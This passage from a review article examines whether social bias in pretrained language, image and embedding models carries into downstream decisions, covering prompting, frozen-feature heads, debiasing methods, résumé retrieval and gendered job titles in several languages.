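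Across occupations, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. On questions from BBQ, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. Having the model reason before answering did not weaken the correlation for gender. Adding up to 100 worked examples to the prompt for Llama 3 8B did not weaken it either. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or above even when every example went against the stereotype.

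The team then tried to remove the bias by changing the prompt. Some of the Llama 3 8B results below come from an earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), which also includes tests of prompts that asked for prejudice. The bias column shows the average size of the bias across occupations, ignoring its direction.

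| Prompt | Bias (points) | Correlation with intrinsic bias |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Asks for gender equality | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| Asks for misogyny | 32.8 | 0.97 |
| Has the model explain possible stereotypes first | 29.0 | 0.97 |
| Uses neutral placeholders first, then the real words | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| States that most people in each job are of the unexpected gender | 9.3 | −0.47 |
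| States that all of them are | 18.1 | −0.62 |

Placeholders worked well in some cases, but the correlation stayed at 0.95 in Mistral and 0.93 in Falcon. Stating the reverse stereotype for everyone in a job produced negative correlations in three of the four models, but Falcon's stayed positive at 0.87. A negative correlation does not remove the bias, since the model now favours women for jobs where it previously favoured men. The debiasing prompts were also inconsistent on the BBQ questions about other groups.

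### Strong associations and nearly equal decisions

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found almost no link between association and decision in newer models, although it too used prompting. It tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames, some common and others belonging to the country's elite. When forced to divide 100 points between outcomes such as more and less prestigious universities, Gemini gave the high-status outcomes 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones, and Claude gave them 54 more.

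The models then scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with each candidate's surname varied and the evidence kept identical. In five models, including Claude and Gemini, the results ruled out an elite-surname effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. Results for the other three were borderline or imprecise and showed no consistent advantage for elite names. Across the eight models, the correlation between the association and the surname's effect on decisions was only 0.20.

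That correlation is weak evidence by itself. With eight models, a value of 0.20 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and the effects are all so close to zero that they vary little between models. The near-zero effects in models with strong associations are more informative.

They also fit a detail in the Apple results. When prompted with a plain question, Llama 3 8B had an average bias of 48.7 points on the ambiguous sentences but 7.3 on those where the grammar gives the answer. Abdullah X's candidates came with explicit evidence of merit, which gave the models better information than a surname. Removing the explicit weights for each criterion did not restore a reliable surname effect. Prompted models therefore seem to rely on stereotypes mainly when the input leaves the answer open, though both studies used artificial tasks, and real applications are often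 less clear.

### Why the findings clash

Results for fine-tuning and prompting differ partly because the bias can come from different sources. Steed and colleagues trained every weight on very large labelled datasets, which could have introduced the bias even if pretraining did not. A model prompted without worked examples has no task data, so its bias can come only from its weights or the wording of the prompt, and some transfer is almost guaranteed.

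The format of the measures also matters. The Apple team used one measure for both sides of the comparison, which avoids the mismatches that caused problems in earlier work. But both sides also used the same sentences and the same weights, so a correlation of 0.94 shows that a model is consistent when given the same sentence in two formats. It doesn't show that the bias would reappear in a different task, and *Choose Your Lenses* gives a reason to doubt that it would.

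Correlation also ignores the size of the bias. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell by more than half, from 22.0 points in plain continuation to 9.9 with a multiple-choice question, but the occupations kept roughly the same order and the correlation was 0.94. Similarly, the requests for equality and for misogyny differ by 7 points in bias but by only 0.01 in correlation. Estimating how many people a system would treat unfairly requires the size of the bias.

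Noise works in the other direction and can hide a real link. If two measures are imperfect, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2),

where reliability is the share of a measure's variation that isn't noise. With a true correlation of 0.8 and two measures of reliability 0.5, the expected result is 0.4, which would not be statistically significant across 19 models. Bias benchmarks are often noisy, as the four-point spread between otherwise identical copies of Pythia showed. Cao and colleagues tried to correct for noise and still found no dependable correlation, however, so it is probably not the whole explanation.

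### Why a high correlation doesn't prove cause

A model's intrinsic bias can correlate with the finished system's bias without causing it. Suppose the pretraining corpus and the task labels both reflect the same social pattern, such as the rarity of female surgeons. For each occupation, the model's bias is C, the part due to this pattern, plus some unrelated variation, and the system's bias is C plus some other unrelated variation. If C has a variance of 4 across occupations and each of the other parts has a variance of 1, the two biases correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, even though removing the model's bias would not change the system's.

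Comparing different models introduces other common causes, such as model size. A larger model may learn both the stereotypes in its corpus and the prejudices in its task labels more accurately than a smaller one. Intrinsic and extrinsic bias would then rise together across models, even if all the extrinsic bias came from the labels. The Apple correlations are across occupations within one model, so differences in size can't explain them, but Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about cause either.

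A correlation near zero also doesn't rule out a causal effect, because noisy measures or task data that introduce the same bias can hide it. A test that changes only the model therefore needs task data that don't introduce that bias. Fine-tuning complicates the test because it changes the model again. Arzaghi and colleagues avoided this problem by training only a head on frozen features.

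## Does a model's own bias reach the decisions when the model stays frozen?

In the main experiment on this question, researchers reduced a measured stereotype in language models by about 90%, then trained new heads on the frozen features. But most of the gaps in the resulting decisions changed by less than 0.03. Experiments on image models suggest that more bias reaches the decisions when the frozen features lack the information a head would need to correct it.

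### Balancing a model's answers

Arzaghi and colleagues tested post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). They asked each model questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", offering "women" and "men" as answers. They scaled the two answers' probabilities to add up to 1 and called the difference between them the gap. A gap of 0 means the model favours neither answer.

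Their method, fairness-aware concept unlearning (FACU), retrains all the model's weights to minimise

−λ₁ L_unlearn + λ₂ L_learn + λ₃ L_gap + λ₄ L_norm.

L_unlearn is the usual prediction loss on the stereotyped answer, and its minus sign makes that answer less probable. L_learn is the same loss on the opposite answer. L_gap is the squared difference between the two probabilities, and L_norm measures how far the model's predictions on neutral prompts have moved from the originals. The λs weight the terms. Without L_gap, the procedure reversed the stereotype in the two smaller models. In Gemma, the probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 0.807 to 0.000.

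With all four terms, the gap fell from 0.560 to 0.059 in Llama, from 0.614 to 0.092 in Gemma and from 0.418 to 0.029 in Phi. These figures probably overstate the change because they match the difference between the average probabilities, so questions on which the model now leans in opposite directions can cancel out. The effect was also weaker on text unlike the training questions. On CrowS-Pairs, Llama's gap fell from 0.616 to 0.427, and Phi's from 0.631 to 0.600.

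### From the features to the decisions

Arzaghi and colleagues then took each model before and after FACU, froze it, and trained logistic regressions on its vectors for three tasks. The tasks were Adult, the income task described earlier; ACS Employment, predicting which of 22,835 people in Utah had a job; and German Credit, sorting 1,000 borrowers into good and bad risks. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on the raw tables, without a language model.

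| | Raw table | Llama features | Llama features after FACU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity gap | 0.326 | 0.302 | 0.299 |
| Adult, equalized odds gap | 0.365 | 0.312 | 0.291 |
| ACS Employment, demographic parity gap | 0.215 | 0.084 | 0.071 |
| ACS Employment, equalized odds gap | 0.612 | 0.268 | 0.258 |
| German Credit, demographic parity gap | 0.095 | 0.079 | 0.073 |
| German Credit, equalized odds gap | 0.160 | 0.171 | 0.152 |

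The improvements are small, but 24 of the 27 gaps shrank, counting all three models and a third measure, the difference in accuracy between men and women. The three exceptions all came from Gemma on German Credit, where the equalized odds gap rose from 0.094 to 0.141. That dataset is too small for these exceptions to be strong evidence. If a fifth of its rows formed the test set and were split evenly by sex and true outcome, each of the four groups would have 50 people, and one changed decision would move a group's rate by 0.02.

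The paper's significance tests match only its results for fine-tuned models. Eight of the nine comparisons with frozen models improved on each measure, so the same test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for each. But the nine comparisons reuse three datasets, so they aren't independent, and the evidence is weaker than the p-values indicate.

A more serious problem is that the study has no control. FACU changes every weight in the model, and any retraining might shift a gap by 0.003. Retraining a copy on unrelated questions would show how large those shifts are. The researchers also had the version of Gemma with its stereotype reversed, but they report no decisions based on its features. If the stereotype affected the decisions, the gaps should have moved further in that version. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that the gap changes steadily with the size of the stereotype.

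On ACS Employment, replacing the raw table with Llama's ordinary features reduced the demographic parity gap by 0.131, ten times the further reduction from FACU. Most of the disparity therefore arises without a language model, and on the two larger datasets the model's features reduced it. This may be partly because the regression on the raw table predicted less accurately (70.1% compared with 74.7%).

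### What a retrained head can undo

A retrained head can cancel many changes to the features. Suppose that debiasing multiplies every vector v by an invertible matrix A, which is a linear change that loses no information. If the old head had weights w, a new head with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw gives each person the score

((A⁻¹)ᵀw) · (Av) = w · v,

exactly as before. With no penalty on large weights, training the new head on the same labels leads to the same decisions. Debiasing can change them only if it adds or removes information that a linear head can use, or if a penalty makes the new weights too costly. FACU's changes are not purely linear, so some effect is possible, but there is no reason to expect it to match the fall in the stereotype.

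The head can also learn to use sex independently of any bias in Llama, because sex helps predict employment. Every input states the person's sex, and in the ACS data 51% of men and 41% of women had jobs. A perfect predictor would therefore have a demographic parity gap of 0.10. Llama's features gave a smaller gap of 0.084 before FACU, so lowering it to 0.071 is not clearly an improvement. The equalized odds gap, which accounts for the real difference in employment, fell by 0.010.

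Arzaghi and colleagues did not test the conditions in which a stereotype is more likely to affect the decisions, such as when the input leaves out the person's sex.

Further experiments changed the task data as well, using counterfactual data augmentation. This method adds a copy of every training row with the person's sex switched, so that sex alone no longer predicts the outcome. The table shows the demographic parity gap on ACS Employment with frozen features.

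| | No change | Augmentation only | FACU only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Gemma | 0.071 | 0.061 | 0.054 | 0.014 |
| Phi | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.016 |

The two changes together did far more than the sum of their separate effects. The equalized odds gap also fell sharply, from 0.268 to 0.167 in Llama. This fits Steed and colleagues' finding that either pretraining or the task data could introduce the same bias in toxicity detection. But on the Adult dataset, the combination left Llama's parity gap at 0.288, barely below the 0.291 from augmentation alone, so the result may be specific to one dataset.

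### Biases that a head cannot correct

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues planted biases in image classifiers. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and pretrained a network on the result. They then adapted the network to other image collections that contained no yellow squares. In the fixed-feature setting, they trained only a new last layer, a linear head on frozen features. In the full-network setting, they trained every weight.

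Across a range of target datasets, adding the square to test images made the fixed-feature classifiers misclassify ones they had previously got right. The head's training images contained no squares, so it had no examples from which to learn to ignore them. The effect was weaker when the full network was trained, and most of the other network designs tested showed little of it.

Salman and colleagues also debiased the target data by adding the square at random to images of every class. This eliminated the effect when they trained the full network, but not when they kept its features fixed. This result is the clearest evidence that freezing a model can preserve a bias that further training would have removed.

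The results for gender were different. The researchers pretrained a network to tell young faces from old ones, using 4,000 young women and 4,000 old men but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. They then retrained it on 2,500 faces from each group. Both the fixed-feature and the full-network classifiers remained more sensitive to gender than classifiers pretrained on balanced data. The pretraining and target tasks were the same, so the network probably did well from the start of retraining and changed little.

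A head trained on balanced faces could correct this bias only if the features encoded gender separately from apparent age. A small network trained only to judge age may have merged the two. A language model's vectors usually retain much more information, and in Arzaghi and colleagues' tasks the text states the person's sex. The face experiment may therefore overstate how much bias would carry over from a frozen language model.

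Pretraining data can also underrepresent a group. In *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models in the same way on 904,170 retinal photographs from either a London eye hospital or a Shanghai screening programme. People under 40 accounted for 1.5% of the London images and 27.9% of the Shanghai ones, while people over 70 accounted for 51.8% and 3.6%, respectively.

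When the researchers trained linear heads to detect diabetic eye disease in London patients, the frozen Shanghai model's AUC was 0.073 higher than the London model's for patients under 40 and 0.047 lower for those over 70. Full fine-tuning produced the same age pattern. The cohorts also differed in cameras and in how common disease was, but a further experiment points to age. Replacing about a third of the London images with synthetic images of younger eyes improved detection in young patients, whether the model was frozen or fine-tuned.

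There was no such pattern for sex or ethnicity. The Shanghai programme included only Chinese participants, yet its model sometimes did better than the London model on White and Black patients. Zhou and colleagues suggest that age matters more because it changes the visible structure of the eye, and they found clear differences between age groups in the models' features. These results show that the make-up of the pretraining data can affect a frozen system's accuracy for one group and not another, though they concern gaps in the data rather than learned stereotypes.

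### Taking group information out of the features

Another way to test a frozen model's influence is to remove information about a group from its vectors and retrain the head. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with six frozen image models and 230,697 chest X-rays. For each patient characteristic, they subtracted the part of the vectors that a linear regression could predict from it.

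| | AUC for predicting the characteristic | Loss of AUC in diagnosis after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The vectors clearly encoded sex and race, but the heads barely used them. How strongly a characteristic was associated with a diagnosis in the task data explained about half of the variation in how much the heads relied on that characteristic, while differences between the models explained no detectable part. Removing race also left the gap in accuracy between racial groups almost unchanged, at 0.070 compared with 0.071. Kim and colleagues attribute that gap mainly to differences in how findings appear and how common they are in each group, plus some noise from the smaller groups.

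Askari and Golnari (2026) obtained a different result for age in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. They erased linear information about sex, race and age from the frozen vectors of BiomedCLIP, a model pretrained on scientific images and their captions, and trained small neural networks as heads. They measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which a system classifies ill patients as healthy. The rate for patients under 40 was 0.167 higher than for the largest age group before the erasure and 0.054 higher after it. The 95% interval for the reduction was 0.073 to 0.153, based on only three runs. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 0.095 to 0.044, but the drop was too uncertain to count as a change.

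The improvement came with a drop of about 0.02 in overall AUC. Patients over 80 had been slightly less likely than the largest group to be underdiagnosed, and they became slightly more likely. In RAD-DINO, a model pretrained on X-rays, the gap for the under-40s fell only from 0.136 to 0.101.

Kim and colleagues had also removed age, together with two heart conditions, and found no reduction in age gaps. The different measures could explain the disagreement. Kim and colleagues used the AUC within each group, which depends only on whether ill patients in that group score higher than healthy ones. If a head lowers every young patient's score by the same amount, the AUC for young patients doesn't change, but more of those who are ill fall below the threshold for a diagnosis, which raises their underdiagnosis rate.

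The age gap probably comes from the task data too. Kim and colleagues found that age was strongly associated with the diagnoses in their X-rays, so a head can predict them better by treating youth as a sign of health. The frozen model makes the patient's age available to the head, much as the embeddings in the admissions experiment made gender available.

Changes to frozen features can still improve fairness on tasks they were not designed for. *FairSplit* (2026) keeps only the part of a frozen image model's vectors that it identifies as fair for one task. A new linear head then learned to use the reduced vectors to judge whether a person in a photograph was young. With three different frozen models, every fairness measure improved, and the heads kept at least 95% of their average precision.

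### Do adapted models end up alike?

CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions, and developers often reuse its image vectors in other systems. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) selected ten versions of CLIP that were about equally accurate but had different levels of social bias. They used each version to build a system to answer questions about images and write captions. They froze both CLIP and a small language model, and trained only a two-layer network that converts CLIP's vectors into inputs for the language model.

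None of the study's 28 correlations between bias in CLIP and bias in the finished systems was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. The measures of CLIP's bias were also unstable. For example, the version with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures containing guitars.

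Ramos and colleagues think bias failed to transfer because training made the systems alike. They measured how similar each pair of images was in each version, then compared these patterns between versions. The average agreement was 0.940 for CLIP's own vectors and 0.994 for the output of the trained connecting network.

CLIP stayed frozen throughout, but this did not prevent the convergence, because the vectors converged in the trained part that followed it. A similar effect seems likely with an ordinary head, because heads trained on the same labels learn to give similar scores even when their features differ. Ramos and colleagues did not test such heads, so this is an inference.

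The proposed explanation for the missing transfer is plausible but unproven. An average over all pairs of images can be very high even if the systems treat a small group differently. A stronger test would be to train the connecting network for different lengths of time and check whether CLIP's bias matters less as the systems become more alike.

*Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* also found that the accuracy gaps between age groups and between the sexes were about the same for every pretrained model it tested. Zhou and colleagues' age results show that this doesn't always hold.

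### Frozen and fine-tuned use compared

If freezing preserved more of a model's bias than fine-tuning did, debiasing the model should help a frozen system more. Arzaghi and colleagues tested debiasing on both frozen and fine-tuned systems, using LoRA for the fine-tuning. The table shows the average reduction in each gap across their three models, excluding the small German Credit dataset.

| | Frozen features | Fine-tuned with LoRA |
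|---|---|---|
| ACS Employment, demographic parity gap | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| ACS Employment, equalized odds gap | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Adult, demographic parity gap | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Adult, equalized odds gap | 0.010 | 0.031 |

FACU helped the frozen systems more on one measure and the fine-tuned systems more on two, so freezing did not consistently make the model's own bias more important. Debiasing may have survived fine-tuning so well because a LoRA-trained model starts from the original model's way of answering, whereas a new head is trained from scratch.

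Freezing also stops training from reshaping the model's features to fit bias in the task data, as full fine-tuning can, because a head can only reweight the features it receives. *SWiFT* (2025), which compares ways of reducing bias in existing classifiers, found that retraining only the last layer generally produced less bias than full fine-tuning, and usually better predictions too. In some cases, though, the last-layer classifiers predicted poorly, which the paper attributes to frozen features that had not kept useful information separate from biased information.

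Prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, and studies have found it both less fair and fairer than fine-tuning. On tabular data, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that fine-tuned language models were significantly fairer than prompted ones in 72.2% of comparisons. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* found that fine-tuned models were less fair. Their rates of detecting stigmatising language differed by an average of 0.037 between the sexes, 0.046 between racial groups and 0.077 between age groups, while no average difference for prompted models exceeded 0.016. The paper suggests that the fine-tuned models had picked up imbalances in their training examples, which is much less likely to happen with a prompted model given at most 16 examples.

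## What happens when frozen embeddings rank people and documents directly?

A search engine can rank people with frozen embeddings without training a head. It embeds a job advertisement and every résumé, then ranks the résumés by the cosine between each one's vector and the advertisement's. This stage uses no past hiring decisions, so they can't add label bias, but there are also no labelled examples to correct the model. A change to the vectors should therefore matter more here than in Arzaghi and colleagues' experiments, where a new head could cancel any invertible linear change. Multiplying both vectors by a matrix generally changes the cosine between them, unless the matrix only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the space.

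Human judgements may still have shaped the model earlier, because developers usually train embedding models on pairs of texts that belong together. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) cites previous work that traced gender bias in search partly to such judgements.

### A small shift near the cut-off

If the query vector q and the résumé vector v both have length 1, their cosine is q · v. Changing the name at the top of the résumé moves its vector to v′ and changes the score by

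q · (v′ − v).

The score changes only when the vector moves along q. A new name might move the vector by 0.05 but change the score by only 0.0012, if nearly all of that movement is at right angles to q. The same name change can raise the score for one job and lower it for another.

Suppose a recruiter reads the top ten of 200 applicants, and changing one applicant's first name lowers their score by 0.0012 (an invented figure).

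| Applicant | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.7131 | 8 | 8 |
| Applicant with changed name | 0.7124 → 0.7112 | 9 | 11 |
| J | 0.7121 | 10 | 9 |
| K | 0.7117 | 11 | 10 |
| L | 0.7109 | 12 | 12 |

A small shift in score can keep a recruiter from seeing an applicant, even though the applicant's qualifications haven't changed. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), résumés from the advertised occupation scored 0.0437 higher on average than résumés from other occupations. A shift of 0.0012 is less than 3% of that difference. It would rarely put an engineer above an accountant for an accounting job, but it can easily reorder two similar accountants. The applicant drops one place for each rival whose score lies in the gap, so the same shift moves them down more places in a larger pool.

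### Résumés with different names

Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models built on Mistral 7B, an open language model, without training them further. They took 554 real résumés and 571 job advertisements in nine occupations and put a name at the top of each résumé. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. The first names came from four lists of 20, one each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In total, the researchers compared résumés with advertisements over three million times.

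For each model and occupation, they selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each advertisement and used a chi-square test to check whether the groups appeared equally often. Three models and nine occupations give 27 tests for each pair of groups.

| Groups compared | First group favoured (% of tests) | Second group favoured (% of tests) |
|---|---|---|
| White / Black | 85.1 | 8.6 |
| Men / women | 51.9 | 11.1 |
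| White men / Black men | 100 | 0 |
| White women / Black women | 48.1 | 25.9 |
| Black women / Black men | 66.7 | 14.8 |
| White women / White men | 25.9 | 18.5 |

Black men did worst by far. The overall advantage for men is harder to interpret, because the last two rows show women ahead more often than men within each race. These results can both be true, since each test takes the top 10% of a different pool and the table counts only how often a group was ahead, not by how much. But the mismatch makes the gender result less secure than the result for Black men.

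The favoured groups did not match the makeup of the workforce. Female names did better in some tests for engineers, although only 15% of American engineers in that category are women. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the models treat White and male as a default, and that occupational stereotypes learned from text explain little of the pattern. A test for those stereotypes might therefore have missed this bias.

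### Rarity, spelling and race

Whether White or Black names do better depends on how common the names are. In the main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as frequent in the Dolma corpus as the Black names, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were as rare as the Black ones, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in only 22.2%.

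White applicants tend to have more common names, so the first version is closer to what real applicants would experience. The second suggests that the cause may be a name's rarity rather than its racial association. Neither version isolates race. The rarer White names include Ethel, Mildred and Wilbert, which may suggest an older applicant, and the Black men's names include Abdul and Mohammad, which may suggest a religion. The frequency matching is also rough. The count for "May" presumably includes the month, and the researchers matched only first names, so full names can still differ greatly in frequency. "John Williams" occurs 643,330 times in Dolma and "Mohammad Williams" three times.

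Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, compared name changes with other edits. The model was ColBERTv2, which keeps a vector for every token and adds up the best match for each token of the query:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ),

where qᵢ is a token of the query and dⱼ a token of the document. Switching between names such as Emily and Lakisha changed the score by 11.4% on average. Replacing Emily with an invented string such as "Zephyrox" changed it by 13.7%. Switching Harvard and Stanford changed it by 4.7%, and changing a number word by 1.5%.

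A large response to a new name therefore doesn't by itself show racial or gender bias, because a meaningless string produces one too. The results don't rule bias out either. In a larger set of 60 names, Kong could partly predict a name's effect on some of the scores from the race and gender associated with it (R² = 0.109), but also from its spelling (R² = 0.128). These predictors overlap, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Kong also used only five word pairs for each kind of edit and ran ColBERTv2 in a non-standard way, so the percentages may not hold for a deployed system.

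### Many comparisons from few people

Wilson and Caliskan's three million comparisons provide much less evidence than three million independent ones would, because they reuse the same résumés under different names. The smallest occupation, secondary school teachers, had 20 résumés. With 80 names each, these make 1,600 documents, and the 160 in the top 10% might be versions of only a few résumés. A chi-square test assumes the documents are independent, so a small difference can too easily appear significant.

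Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, made and then corrected a similar mistake in an audit of embedding models for recruitment. The first analysis compared up to 290 million pairs of biographies from only a few thousand people, and gave a p-value of practically zero for a difference in average cosine of just 0.0046. The corrected analysis treated each of 28 professions as one observation.

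Yadav's main finding is that knowledge distillation, a kind of fine-tuning, made a model more biased. Within each profession, the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies fell from 0.776 to 0.599. But this measure doesn't compare those pairs with pairs of the same gender, so a model that spreads all biographies further apart will also score as more biased. When Yadav adjusted for the overall shape of the embedding space, the difference was unstable and sometimes reversed. A second benchmark gave the finding some support, but Yadav didn't measure rankings and says that bias in the embeddings doesn't prove bias in a ranking.

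*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) measured rankings and confirms part of Wilson and Caliskan's result. Every model it tested selected some demographic groups more than others, but the favoured groups differed between models. In the most uneven model, the top résumés were unbalanced for 6.9% of job posts and, when posts were pooled by occupation, for 45.5% of occupations. The paper attributes this increase mostly to the sensitivity of its measure. If it used the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would flag about 5% of job posts, so the result for individual posts is weak.

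The direction of the bias is different again when a chat model is prompted to judge applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 such models, and only the old GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men, by 1.9 percentage points. Ten favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. The paper suggests that post-training shifted the models towards women and minorities. An audit of a company's chatbot could therefore show the opposite bias from an audit of its résumé search.

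### Gendered job titles in five languages

In many languages, an applicant's gender appears throughout a profile even without a name. In French, an experienced consultant is "un consultant expérimenté" if male and "une consultante expérimentée" if female. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tests how such forms affect rankings. The researchers, who work for the freelancer marketplace Malt, used a language model to write 4,019 profiles based on patterns in 660,000 real ones. For 669 profiles, they made a second version that differed only in its gendered wording. They then ranked each version separately against the same competitors for 200 project briefs.

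They report three measures. The first, the overlap, asks how stable the top ten is:

overlap = (cases with both versions in the top ten) / (cases with at least one version in the top ten).

An overlap of 1 means that the wording never decided who appeared. The second measure is the average number of places between the two versions. The third is the direction, the rank-biserial correlation. It orders the changes by size, gives the smallest a weight of 1, the next a weight of 2 and so on, and computes

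direction = (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻),

where W⁺ is the total weight of changes that favour the feminine version and W⁻ the total for the masculine one. If the feminine version ranks 40 places lower for one brief, 2 lower for another and 1 higher for a third, the weights are 3, 2 and 1, and the direction is (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67.

In English and Dutch, all 11 embedding models had an overlap of 1.00, and the average change was less than half a place. Results in the other three languages were much less stable. Each cell below gives the overlap, followed by the direction.

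| Model | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (base) | 0.20, −0.99 | 0.41, −0.98 | 0.25, −0.97 |
| Nomic Embed (v2) | 0.42, −0.82 | 0.44, −0.78 | 0.74, −0.70 |
| Arctic Embed (m) | 0.62, −0.03 | 0.73, 0.25 | 0.84, 0.26 |
| Arctic Embed (v2, l) | 0.74, −0.04 | 0.53, 0.12 | 0.73, −0.10 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.83, −0.22 | 0.80, −0.21 | 0.72, −0.46 |

With E5 (base), changing the gender of a French profile moved it by 525 places on average, and the masculine version almost always ranked higher. Most of these moves were far below the positions a recruiter would read, so the overlap matters more. But the overlap is based on little data. If the twins are spread evenly over the five languages and compete with all 4,019 profiles, only about 70 twin-brief combinations per language would reach the top ten.

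The direction also has to be read alongside the other measures. In English, E5 (base) scored −0.99 and Qwen3 scored 0.98, near opposite extremes, but the changes were smaller than half a place, so neither bias was extreme. In French, Arctic Embed (m) favoured neither gender overall but moved profiles by 162 places on average, so a freelancer's visibility could still depend on a word ending.

The stable English results don't contradict Wilson and Caliskan's findings, because the English twins differed by a few pronouns at most and Jouanneau and colleagues changed no names. Their study provides little evidence about bias in English, but it shows that auditing a model in English isn't enough to certify it for use in French.

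Accuracy and stability did not conflict much. Arctic Embed (v2, l) found suitable freelancers most reliably and showed little preference for either gender. A model's size predicted its stability poorly.

Jouanneau and colleagues think the masculine advantage may arise because models place feminine job titles further from their English translations. Simple word matching could also contribute, since if a brief asks for a "consultant", only the masculine profile contains that exact word.

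### Gender and word matching inside the model

Chen and colleagues found that gender and word matching pass through the same parts of a retrieval model. They studied five small models using 118 search queries that mention no gender, such as "career opportunities nurse". Each document had a male, a female and a neutral version. Male versions tended to score higher than female ones, and neutral versions usually scored highest.

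The researchers used activation patching, described earlier, to copy internal vectors between versions of a document and see which ones changed the score. The gendered words already had an effect at the model's input, before any layer had processed them. A related method showed that most of the effect reached the final score through a few attention heads in the last layers. Attention heads move information between tokens and are unrelated to the classifier heads trained on top of a model. In one model, the information moved from the gendered words to a marker token at the start of the text, whose vector represents the whole document. In another, which averages all its token vectors, the information stayed with the gendered words.

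Replacing the output of these attention heads with its average value reduced the differences in score, which confirms that the heads help cause them. But when the comparison involved a neutral version, the largest differences remained. Many of these could be explained without gender bias. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", for example, the neutral document scored higher because it also contained the word "partner". The same heads attended more to query words in relevant documents, so they help the model judge relevance as well as carrying information about gender.

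Chen and colleagues also tried steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal vectors while leaving the weights unchanged. They computed the fixed vector from the average difference between male and female versions. Applying it to the embeddings of gendered words shrank the score differences whether they added or subtracted it, which they acknowledge may simply be the effect of noise. Applying it at the late attention heads gave more control, favouring female documents in one direction and male documents in the other. Steering could make the models worse at finding relevant documents, since the same component handles both relevance and gender, but they did not measure this.

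Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, suggest that gender bias in rankings can be reduced with little loss of quality. Their model builds each word's vector from separate components. Halving the two most sensitive to gender reduced a measure of gender bias in the top ten results from 0.064 to 0.053, while a measure of ranking quality fell only from 0.402 to 0.395. However, they fine-tuned the model for ranking, and someone who has already chosen an ordinary frozen model can't use its unusual design.

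### When gender should affect a ranking

Some searches ought to favour documents about one sex. Chen and colleagues give "pregnancy" and "ovarian cancer" as examples, and contrast them with "how to become CEO" and "salary negotiation tips". The two groups differ in whether a gendered word changes how well a document serves the person searching. A page about ovarian cancer written for women answers the query better than one about cancer in men, but replacing "he" with "she" doesn't improve salary advice.

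By the same reasoning, the neutral documents' top scores are not obviously a fault. A searcher who hasn't mentioned gender may well prefer "Why nursing is a great career choice for you" to the same page addressed to men. The difference in scores between the male and female versions is more worrying, because nothing in the query justifies it.

A correction that makes every ranking insensitive to gender would therefore make the health searches worse while improving the career ones. Nothing in the cosine formula distinguishes the two kinds of search, so a developer would have to decide which queries to correct.

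Ranking people allows far fewer legitimate exceptions. Jobs restricted to one sex are rare, and an employer can state such a requirement openly instead of leaving it to an embedding.

### What a change of name leaves out

Wilson and Caliskan point out that schools, addresses and wording can reveal a person's background, just as names can. They cite research in which women's résumés more often contained "cared" or "volunteered" and men's "repaired" or "competed". The test changes only the name, so it can't detect the effect of these other signs.

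*National Origin Discrimination in Deep-Learning-Powered Automated Resume Screening* (Li, Li and Lu, 2023) describes one way wording could matter. It studies a simpler system that adds up the embeddings of a résumé's words and compares the total with a job post by cosine similarity. Applicants of the same national origin tended to use similar vocabulary, and a job post could match résumés from its writer's own group more closely. An employer might then keep attracting people of its own background even if no résumé carried a name.

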